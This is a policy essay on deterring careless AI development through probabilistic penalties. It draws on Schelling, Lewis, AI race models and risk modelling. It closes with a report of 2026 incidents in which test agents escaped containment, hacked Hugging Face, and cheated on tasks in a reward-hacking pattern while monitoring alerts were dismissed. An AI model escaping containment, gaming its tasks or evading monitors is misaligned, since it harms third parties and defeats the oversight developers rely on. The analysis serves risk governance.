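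Schelling uses threats that carry only a probability to explain the role of small military forces that could not win. Fighting a limited war inflicts losses and raises the chance of a total one. If a government threatens certain all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, it must start that war or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, it can keep its word and still have a 95% chance of avoiding that war. Too low a risk would weaken the threat, but Schelling thinks a moderate risk is prudent when the enemy may be unable to stop, either because events have gathered momentum or because he cannot control his allies or commanders. A moderate risk can still deter the actions he does control.

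That last point fits AI well. Governments can require tests, license developers and close laboratories, but they can't supervise every engineer or guarantee that nobody steals a model. A ruinous penalty for something a government could not have stopped would force other states to either carry out a terrible threat or abandon it, which is the choice Schelling wanted to avoid. A moderate penalty tied to the rules a government sets and enforces would punish it only for what it controls.

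Schelling also distinguishes deterring an act from compelling a rival to stop one already under way. A threat to compel often works by starting the punishment and continuing it until the rival gives in. Schelling suggests that a 1 percent risk of disaster for each week of refusal is roughly equivalent to weekly damage equal to 1 percent of the disaster. Where careless AI development is already happening, a penalty for unsafe practices would have to compel. An annual sanction that ends when the practices improve has much the same form as Schelling's weekly risk, but it endangers nobody. Compelling is usually harder than deterring because the target has to back down in public.

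In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling developed brinkmanship into a contest in risk-taking. Each side accepts more danger than the other would like, and the side that can tolerate less danger gives way, even if it is militarily stronger. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy's naval blockade raised the chance of a clash at sea and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles.

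### How much is really left to chance

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's account leaves out the people who decide. An accident can raise the danger, but even an accidental nuclear explosion becomes a nuclear war only if a leader chooses to respond to it. During the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev could still choose what to do after both events. Pauly and McDermott therefore prefer to picture Schelling's slope as a series of ledges, where a climber who falls to one can still decide what to do next.

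The political scientist Robert Powell raised an earlier version of this objection in 1985. He argued that if leaders stay in control and would never rationally choose annihilation, a limited attack will remain limited and nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that frightened or humiliated leaders may do things whose harms outweigh the benefits, and that their opponents know it. They identify three sources of danger: accidents, leaders who lose control of themselves or misread a warning, and leaders who lose control of others. In most of these cases somebody still makes the decision, but nobody can predict it with confidence. Pauly and McDermott make a theoretical argument, illustrate it with historical cases, and limit it to nuclear crises.

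An AI crossing could involve more pure chance than the wars Schelling had in mind. A nuclear accident becomes a catastrophe only if people respond to it in certain ways, whereas a system that escapes its developer has already crossed the red line without any further action by a leader. Schelling imagined a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and automatically starts a war if the wrong number comes up. The government that set it going cannot stop it, and it runs until the other side meets that government's demands. The box is an exaggerated picture of careless AI development, because a government can order its developers to stop, and engineers may notice an escape and contain it. But its automatic result fits an AI crossing better than it fits a war between governments.

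Pauly and McDermott observe that leaders decide in advance how much risk to build into their nuclear forces, for example by letting officers launch without central approval or by leaving out the locks that prevent unauthorized use. A government that lets AI developers set their own safety rules makes a similar decision, months or years before anything goes wrong. A penalty for unsafe practices targets that decision.

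### Conduct, punishment and escalation

Chance can affect whether careless development produces an AI crossing, whether other states punish it, and whether the resulting dispute escalates out of control. Schelling wrote mostly about the last two. A penalty on unsafe practices responds to the first, the chance that careless development produces a crossing, so his conclusions don't automatically apply to it.

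In brinkmanship, a state deliberately creates risk to pressure an opponent. A pilot who flies dangerously close to a foreign aircraft wants the other government to notice the danger and meet a demand. A developer that skips tests wants to finish sooner and would rather nobody noticed. The risk it creates comes with no demand and might continue even if a rival gave way. Schelling did allow that risk could influence an opponent without anyone intending it, since the precautions both sides take in a crisis create danger of their own. But the opponent in that case can see that its own aggression raises the danger and that restraint would lower it. The neighbors of a careless AI power have no similar way to reduce the danger unless they create one by penalizing its practices.

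A state losing an AI race could engage in real brinkmanship by openly relaxing its safety rules and refusing to restore them until the leader slowed down. Inspectors would find the same unsafe practices as in a state that was merely in a hurry, so a practice penalty would apply in the same way, although a government that took the risk on purpose would probably hold out longer.

The danger of a crossing may also restrain a careless government without any foreign penalty, because the government would suffer from the crossing too. Schelling's formula shows how weak that restraint can be. If carelessness carries a 1 percent chance of a crossing, and care would remove that chance entirely, fear of a crossing will deter the state only if it would lose more than 99 times as much from one as it would gain from carelessness without one. Officials who expect to gain a great deal from AI, or who doubt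 that a crossing would harm them that much, will continue to be careless.

When no crossing happens, people may conclude that the practices were safe. Schelling answers that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game harmless. If a hypothetical State A runs a 10 percent chance of a crossing each year, it has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. At a 1 percent yearly risk, that chance is 90 percent, so a decade without a crossing would be very little evidence that the practices were safe.

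The comparison is limited because a revolver has a known number of chambers, while nobody knows the odds for an AI laboratory. A clean record should therefore change estimates somewhat. If critics had claimed a 50 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, ten quiet years would almost refute them, since at that risk the chance of ten quiet years is about one in a thousand. Quiet years can rule out the most alarming estimates, but they cannot rule out a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, which would be enough to justify a penalty.

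The chance that other states will punish a crossing is different in kind, because it depends on tracing the system and then on diplomats choosing to act. "We may punish you" is the sort of statement Schelling warned against, because everyone knows that the coalition can still decide to do nothing. Lewis suggests another reason such odds may deter poorly, though he cites no evidence for it. A criminal may see escaping punishment as a game of skill, his own or his lawyer's, and an equal risk of losing a game of chance might frighten him more. Governments have more reason than most criminals to trust their skill, since they can hide evidence, dispute its meaning and press their allies to vote against sanctions.

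Brinkmanship applies most directly to escalation. A government that punishes a nuclear power for a crossing risks retaliation and a quarrel that neither side can manage. Pauly and McDermott draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to see rival governments as more unified and disciplined than they are. After a crossing, foreign leaders might therefore mistake an accident in a private laboratory for a deliberate attack, and they would have to decide how to respond when fear and anger were strongest. States can discuss a penalty for unsafe practices in a calmer period and talk about test records instead of damage, although a rival's accusation of recklessness can also start a quarrel.

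### Lewis's lottery and the two states

Lewis adapted the title of *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* from Schelling's chapter. He says much of Schelling's discussion applies to criminal punishment, except the part about credibility, presumably because courts seldom have strong reasons to avoid passing sentence. Foreign governments often do have strong reasons not to punish, so penalties for crossings raise both the problem of fairness that courts face and the problem of credibility that nuclear powers face.

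Armies once punished by lottery, executing one soldier in ten of a mutinous regiment. To show that ordinary law does the same in disguise, Lewis starts with a court that makes an attempted murderer draw straws, with a chance of death equal to the risk he imposed on his victim. In the next version, the draw takes place before the trial. Then a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the original crime counts as its own re-enactment, so he loses if the real victim died. Lewis claims that no step makes a significant difference to justice, and that the law we have is therefore as fair as drawing straws.

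To test whether drawing straws is fair, Lewis imagines a debate between a defender and a critic of the lottery. The defender argues that the guilty are treated equally because they face equal odds, and that societies already assign burdens such as military service by lot. The critic objects that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, and under the lottery they don't. The defender replies that courts have never equalized suffering, since they don't lengthen a cheerful prisoner's sentence to match a gloomy one's misery. Lewis thinks the defender is winning, which leaves his own doubt about the lottery's justice unexplained.

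If two states both had State A's careless practices and only one suffered a crossing, punishing that one alone would be a lottery of the kind Lewis describes, and his defense, however strong it is, would apply. It does not cover State B, which took thorough precautions and was unlucky. In every version of Lewis's lottery, the result applies only to a defendant whom the court finds to have knowingly and wrongfully put somebody at risk. A penalty for every crossing requires no such finding, so it would subject State B to a lottery meant for the guilty.

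A defender of crossing penalties could answer that B's odds are only a tenth of A's, in proportion to the risk it imposes. The penalty then becomes something even a careful state might reasonably owe for creating danger, which makes it hard to call a punishment. The defender could instead say that building such systems is wrong, however carefully it is done. In that case B should face a chance of punishment, but so should every state with an advanced AI industry, which makes this an argument for banning the technology.

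The lottery's defender also says that criminals volunteer for the draw by committing the crime. Governments that signed a treaty on red lines would have volunteered in a similar sense, but most of their citizens, who would pay for the lost trade, would not have. This objection applies to any sanction against a country, but it is stronger against a huge penalty that follows an accident than against a small one that a government can end by changing its rules.

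Lewis's account of existing law also includes something close to a practice penalty. He describes the lottery as impure, meaning that even the winners suffer something. An attempted murderer whose victim survives still goes to prison for a short time, partly so that people take the trial seriously when the defendant is certain to escape the worst punishment. The equivalent for AI would be a modest penalty on State A for every year its practices stayed careless, and a larger one if they led to a crossing.

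## How racing rewards risk, and how large a penalty would have to be

The case for practice penalties assumes that a penalty can outweigh what a government hopes to gain from racing ahead in AI (premise 4). This is hard because of race pressure, the incentive to accept more risk because caution may let a rival get ahead. A penalty equal to the average harm of careless development does not account for this pressure, and can be several times too small when the prize is large. Models of AI races help explain why, and they suggest that slowing a careless developer works better than fining it.

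### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winning team with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

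The teams also mind losing, and Armstrong and his coauthors use enmity, *e*, to measure how much. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins one time in *n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

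*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

When μ is 1, two completely hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Five such teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only reduces it to 60 percent for five. The risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners helps a team less when teams differ more in skill.

In the same equation, if outsiders fined each team in proportion to the safety it lacked, the fine for taking no precautions would have to be at least *e* ÷ μ − 1 ÷ *n* to keep every team fully safe. With μ at 1, that minimum is half the value of a working AI when there are two hostile teams and four-fifths when there are five. If outsiders instead punished only a winner whose AI caused a disaster, the penalty would have to equal the value of a working AI when there are two teams and four times that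 value when there are five.

This race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. With two hostile teams and μ at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's skill, a 33 percent risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if both teams know both skills. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

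That complicates practice penalties, because inspectors who read a laboratory's test records also learn how capable its systems are. The inspectors could tell other governments only whether the laboratory met the safety standard, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and find that rivals may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but harder if they learn they are close.

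Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) contrasts races between highly hostile states with races in which the lagging state is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable. In the second kind of race, the lagging state does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

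### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to the race model introduced in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams compete to dominate some field through AI. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions at a cost *c* or skips them. A safe team moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a faster speed *s*. The teams share a market income *b* in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which is split if they tie. A team that always skips precautions has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

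In the main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, the prize is 10,000, and a safe team needs 100 rounds to finish. The table shows the average payoff per round when *s* is 1.5 and *p*ᵣ is 60 percent.

| A team's payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 a round to it, and the market adds 2.4. It keeps these gains 40 percent of the time, which gives an average of 61 a round. A team earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but if both teams skip them, each averages 31 a round instead of the 51 it would get if both took them.

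The level of risk determines whether this dilemma arises. When the prize is much larger than the market income, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*. To predict what teams will actually do, Han and his coauthors imagine a population of teams that copy whoever is doing well, and ask which behavior earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize from one and half from the other, *s* times as fast, if it escapes disaster. Safety therefore spreads when

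1/2 > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *s* × 3/2, or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, these two conditions divide races into three regions:

- **Above 0.78**, the risk is so high that teams settle on safety by themselves.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78**, both teams would be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads. This is the dilemma.
- **Below 0.33**, unsafe development spreads and both teams are better off for it, because the extra speed is worth more than the risk.

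The dilemma is milder near its upper end. Between about 0.67 and 0.78, a team no longer gains by being unsafe when its rival is safe. It would stay safe if it were sure its rival would too, so inspections that reassured both teams might be enough without a penalty. With five teams, the dilemma's upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

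### Punishing with speed, and rewarding with it

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, punishment slows a team instead of fining it. A safe team that sees its rival skip precautions slows that rival in later rounds, but also loses some speed itself. Developers could do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and governments could do it by restricting chip exports. The next table shows, for the same race, the level of risk above which safe teams that punish prevail over unsafe ones, if punishment slows both teams equally.

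| Speed that each team loses | Punishers prevail when *p*ᵣ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

In the last row both teams stop and nobody finishes, yet the punishment works across the whole range of the dilemma. This is because punishers share the prize when they race each other, while an unsafe team that meets a punisher gets nothing. In most models of cooperation, punishment is worthwhile only if it does the punisher little harm, but here a strong punishment works even when it harms the punisher a lot. Free riding is still a problem, because teams that are safe but never punish do just as well as punishers while everyone is safe. Once these teams are common, unsafe teams can return. A coalition of states could likewise become less willing to punish after a few years without violations.

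Taking away an unsafe team's income accomplishes much less. In the 2019 version of the race, an unsafe team has some chance of getting caught and earning nothing from the market in that round. In a short race this does not change the boundaries of the dilemma, even if the team loses its income for many rounds, because the market is worth 2.4 a round and the prize is worth 150. Monitoring matters much more in a long race, where the prize is distant and yearly income is most of what a team can hope for. Governments that believe the decisive advantage is a few years away will therefore be the hardest to influence with fines.

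Punishment can also suppress useful development. Below a *p*ᵣ of 0.33, both teams gain from speed, but safe development can still spread if punishing slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot. If the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1.0 from its rival, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, though both teams would have been better off if both had gone fast. Han and his coauthors call this over-regulation.

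Unlike punishment, rewards do not discourage speed in low-risk races. A rewarding team speeds up a safe partner by slowing itself down, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In the dilemma, though, punishment does at least as well unless giving the reward slows a team considerably and speeds up its partner much more. If a team loses 1.5 in speed and its partner gains 3, rewarding teams do better than unsafe ones when *p*ᵣ is above 0.44. Safe teams that accept rewards but give none do better still, so rewarding teams remain rare, although their presence helps safety spread. Han and his coauthors recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when a high risk is clear early, as with new aircraft and medical products.

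States could reward a rival for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technological competition between great powers, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of supremacy are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

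### Who pays for a disaster

A disaster in this race destroys all the unsafe team's gains and harms nobody else. Han and his coauthors describe AI risk as falling more on individual developers or users than on everyone. The 2019 paper also tests a version in which a disaster destroys some or all of the safe rival's gains. In a short race this makes little difference, because a safe team racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has only 0.6 a round left to lose. People outside the race lose nothing in either version.

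An AI crossing is dangerous mainly because of what it could do to those people, so the warning about over-regulation needs adjusting. Suppose a disaster also does harm *H* to outsiders. Two unsafe teams then do more good than two safe ones, counting everybody, only if

*p*ᵣ < (1 − 1/*s*) × *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

With no harm to outsiders and *s* at 1.5, this gives the original boundary of 0.33. The boundary falls to 0.11 if the harm is twice the prize, and to about 0.003 if it is a hundred times the prize. Much of the haste that is useful in the model would then be reckless.

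The warning still has some force. At a 1 percent risk, harm to outsiders would have to exceed about 32 times the prize before unsafe development did more harm than good, because the model assumes that unsafe teams produce the same benefits in two-thirds of the time. Strict penalties on small risks could be a mistake if haste does bring medicines or economic growth sooner, but they would sacrifice little if it mostly decides which country gets ahead.

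*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal that avoids having to estimate the risk. Teams may promise each other to act safely, and only those that break the promise are punished. Teams that refuse to promise can take risks freely, but teams that do promise stop taking precautions when racing against them. As a result, unsafe development prevails where the risk is low and safe development where it is high, whether the other team or an outside institution punishes the cheating. If the punishment is too weak, some teams promise and then cheat.

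A treaty that penalized only its members would work similarly. But leaving non-members alone makes sense only if their disasters harm no one else. The most reckless state would have the best reason not to sign, and its neighbors would still bear the risk.

### The size of the penalty in a race

In the earlier invented example, taking care cuts a state's yearly chance of a crossing from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and its practice penalty from $100 billion to $10 billion. This section adds a race between two equally matched states for an advantage worth $5 trillion. A year of carelessness raises one state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and a crossing would cost the responsible state $2 trillion of its own.

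- Carelessness is worth 10 percent of $5 trillion, or $500 billion.
- The state's own extra risk costs it 0.9 percent of $2 trillion, or $18 billion.
- The penalty for carelessness must therefore exceed the penalty for care by more than $482 billion.

That is over five times the $90 billion based on harm. If the careful state still paid $10 billion, the careless one would owe at least $492 billion, or about 1.6 percent of American annual output. Other states might manage to impose that once. But if they could inflict at most $1 trillion in total on a major power, as in the earlier example, they would reach that limit in about two years. The crossing penalty would be unworkable, because with a one in four chance of punishment it would have to be about $214 trillion.

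These figures depend heavily on how much carelessness helps. The $90 billion would be enough if a year of carelessness raised the chance of winning by less than about 2.2 percentage points. For example, it would be enough if gaining the ten points took five careless years, because each year would then be worth $100 billion, minus $18 billion of extra risk. Nobody knows the real figure, and a government will act on its own estimate even if that estimate is too high.

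Most of the gain comes at the rival's expense. The table shows each state's expected share of the prize, minus the $18 billion for its own extra risk.

| A state's expected gain | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | $2.5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| State is careless | $2.98 trillion | $2.48 trillion |

Each state gains $482 billion by being careless, whatever the other does. If both are careless, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning the prize, but each has added $18 billion of risk to itself and $90 billion to others, leaving the world $216 billion worse off.

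A penalty equal to the harm works in the economists' basic case but fails here because it leaves out the rival's loss. Careless development takes an expected $500 billion from the rival, and adding that to the $90 billion harm-based penalty gives $590 billion, more than enough to deter carelessness. Courts don't normally make a company pay for customers it wins from a competitor, because customers may benefit from the competition. The argument for counting the loss is stronger when the winner gets ahead only by endangering everyone else.

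### Taking away the lead

A coalition could remove the careless state's advantage instead of fining it. If restrictions on chips or research returned that state's chance of winning to 50 percent, the state would have taken on $18 billion of extra risk without improving its odds. This works whether the prize is $5 trillion or $50 trillion, whereas the necessary fine would rise to almost $5 trillion for the larger prize.

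With a $5 trillion prize, the restrictions would have to remove nearly all of the careless state's ten-point lead, because a remaining lead of more than 0.36 percentage points would still be worth the state's own risk. If the coalition also imposed the $90 billion penalty, it would need to remove only about four-fifths of the lead. In the invented example, every point the restrictions take from the careless state is also worth $50 billion to the rival, which gives the rival a reason to carry out the threat that most sanctions lack. The same incentive might lead it to accuse a careful state of carelessness, and Han and his coauthors acknowledge that competitors may interfere with one another for bad motives.

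Sharing the prize also makes the lead less valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI with general human abilities, finds that sharing reduces the incentive to deploy first. In the invented example, if the winner had to give the loser 40 percent of the prize, winning would be worth only $1 trillion more than losing. Carelessness would then gain a state $82 billion a year after accounting for the risk to itself, so the $90 billion penalty would deter it. States would have to trust the winner to pay when it was strongest.

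The same paper argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when it threatens human survival, although nobody could enforce the liability afterwards. That seems right only if the developer must put something at stake beforehand, such as a deposit or insurance premium. The paper also finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its final stage unstable.

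A penalty that takes away the lead could go too far, because players who fall behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a similar race in pairs. Safe choices moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe choices by 1.5, but unsafe choices also built up a private risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising that maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when they had fallen behind, and after their opponent had chosen it.

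The planned tests in this experiment found nothing, and the results about falling behind came from later exploratory analysis, so another group should repeat them. A game between two volunteers also differs greatly from a contest between governments. But the results are consistent with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states that each race or pause, and finds that the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. A penalty that left a careless state well behind could make it more reckless. Restrictions that brought the state back level with its rival, and ended when its practices improved, would be less likely to do so.

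### Race pressure in 2026, and safety that pays for speed

The AI industry openly discusses race pressure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that some in the industry object to proposals for restraint because a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models whether companies could slow down without government help, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Other American AI executives soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Leaders who want everyone to slow down but fear doing it alone are describing race pressure. Their statements are weaker evidence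 that they have already accepted a particular danger because of a rival. They are weaker still as evidence about governments, whose race pressure is an unmeasured assumption in the models.

Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and does not limit speed, so each laboratory still gains as much as before by moving faster. In Gan's model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a rule set the same pace for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

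Safer methods reduce risk less than they otherwise would in this race, because laboratories use part of the added safety to go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept their original speed. But they raise the share of their computing power spent on making AI more capable from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Governments that penalized missing tests but ignored speed could expect a similar loss, so they would probably have to judge speed too.

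Gan's figures also imply that, to hold laboratories to the pace that is best for them jointly, a penalty would have to take about 2.7 percent of a laboratory's expected payoff for every month it gains on the others. At that pace, each month gained raises the laboratory's payoff by about 2.75 percent, while the added danger lowers it by less than 0.1 percent. The harm to the other two laboratories equals only about 0.17 percent of the payoff, so a penalty based on that harm would be about a sixteenth of the size needed.

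Those numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk is 25 percent, removing the competition for the prize closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90 percent in the main case.

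## Judging the chance of a crossing from safety practices

Every penalty calculated so far depended on an invented crossing probability. Using a practice penalty in reality requires outsiders who can judge a state's risk from its safety practices (premise 5). Three incidents in 2026 suggest that inspectors inside a laboratory could find many dangerous weaknesses before they cause harm, while outsiders who read only published documents would miss most of them. Nobody can yet turn such findings into a reliable probability, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A penalty tied to grades is therefore easier to defend than one proportional to the estimated risk.

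### What an assessor could look at

An assessor might work for a rival government, an international agency or a private auditor. The table lists the main evidence and who can usually see it.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's laws and inspectorate | What developers must do, and whether anyone checks | Anyone |
| Written safety framework | What a developer promises to do as its systems become more dangerous | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
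| Tests before release | Some of what a system can do, and how it behaves when tested | Anyone in summary, invited evaluators in more detail |
| Incident reports | Which safeguards have failed | Anyone, once somebody discloses the incident |
| Outside evaluators' access | Whether outsiders choose what they examine | Partly public |
| Containment | Whether a system under test can reach other networks | The developer and its testing partners |
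| Monitoring | Whether staff would notice trouble in time to stop it | The developer |
| Security | How hard it would be to steal a system | The developer |

Containment, monitoring and security matter most to whether a system escapes, and a developer can keep all three secret. Public registers of incidents help a little. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor, gives a short AI-written summary of one of the 2026 cases. An assessor can learn from it that something went wrong and roughly why, but only because the company had disclosed it.

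An assessor should examine the state's own rules separately because the penalty would fall on the state. The assessor can ask whether the law requires containment and monitoring, whether an inspectorate has staff able to check compliance, and whether that inspectorate has ever stopped a test. Without rules, even a state with careful developers depends on them staying careful when a rival catches up.

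### Checklists, grades and probabilities

A checklist records whether a laboratory follows a given practice, such as isolating dangerous systems during tests. Two assessors will usually agree on the answers, so a government will find the result hard to dispute. But a safeguard that exists mainly on paper gets the same tick as one that works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but left them off for contractors' chats until April 2026. An assessor who asked during those eleven months whether Anthropic had such filters would have ticked yes.

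A grade records how well a laboratory or state does something, on a scale from 1 to 5 or from "very low" to "high". For example, the same article reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold. Governments could still attach a fixed penalty to each grade, as long as the grades rank states in the right order.

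The *p* in the formula *p* × *H* must be a probability, but the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI doesn't require developers to give one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they can express their estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or words. Two developers could therefore both comply with the code even if their estimates can't be compared.

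### How a risk model produces a probability

Engineers estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened by breaking them into steps. In a large 1975 study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor and estimated the probability of each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, surveys attempts to do the same for AI.

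A very simple model of an AI escape could multiply four numbers, all invented here:

- A state's laboratories run 10,000 tests a year on dangerous systems.
- The system tries to get out in 1 test in 1,000.
- Containment fails in 1 attempt in 100.
- Monitoring misses 1 in 10 of the systems that get past containment.

The result is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of an escape each year, the figure used earlier for careless development. If containment failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance would fall to 0.1 percent, the figure for careful development.

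Real models are more complex. Malcolm Murray and colleagues start from historical data on attacks, ask experts how much an AI system with given test results would raise the probability of each step, and estimate a range for yearly damage. Krystal Jackson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so they can update the estimate after a new test result or incident. Both teams have worked mainly on cyberattacks that people carry out with help from AI. The chance that a system gets out by itself is harder to estimate, because there are no comparable past cases.

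Small errors multiply in these models. If each of the three probabilities in the example is too low by a factor of 2.2, the final answer is too low by a factor of more than ten.

Most current models also assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely justified according to the workshop paper. Suppose that monitoring usually works well, but nobody watches a connection that everyone believes is closed. Whenever containment fails through such a connection, monitoring fails too. If every containment failure in the example were of this kind, the yearly chance of an escape would be about 10 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the assessors had measured each safeguard correctly on its own. Estimating the dependence between every pair of quantities takes a lot of work, because a model with five quantities has ten pairs and a model with ten has 45.

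A model includes only the scenarios its builders thought of, so the workshop's participants suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. A penalty calculated from a lower bound will be too small. Researchers also can't check the estimates against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. They can still check parts of a model, for instance by running trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, or by varying the inputs to see how much the estimate changes.

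Experts have to supply many of the missing numbers, but few people understand both AI systems and the danger in question. Some researchers have used language models instead of human experts. The paper warns that this may be circular, because the models making the estimates share their design with the systems being assessed.

Workshop participants hoped that combining many weak sources of evidence would yield "at least order-of-magnitude estimates". They were more optimistic about comparisons, since two models may give different estimates of total damage but still show the same safeguard to be more effective. If the same is true of states, assessors could correctly rank a careless state as riskier than a careful one even if both probability estimates were wrong. This is the opinion of 22 experts, and nobody has tested it on states.

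### Three incidents as a test

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems several times. Governments had not agreed on a red line against this, but the break-ins resemble crossings because no developer or government had chosen them.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI blames both the models' misaligned behavior and its own safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that agents tried to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions online. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to it. OpenAI also says it could have responded sooner to some early signs. In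 late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that staff on call decided the test could continue. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that, to see how far the models could go, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

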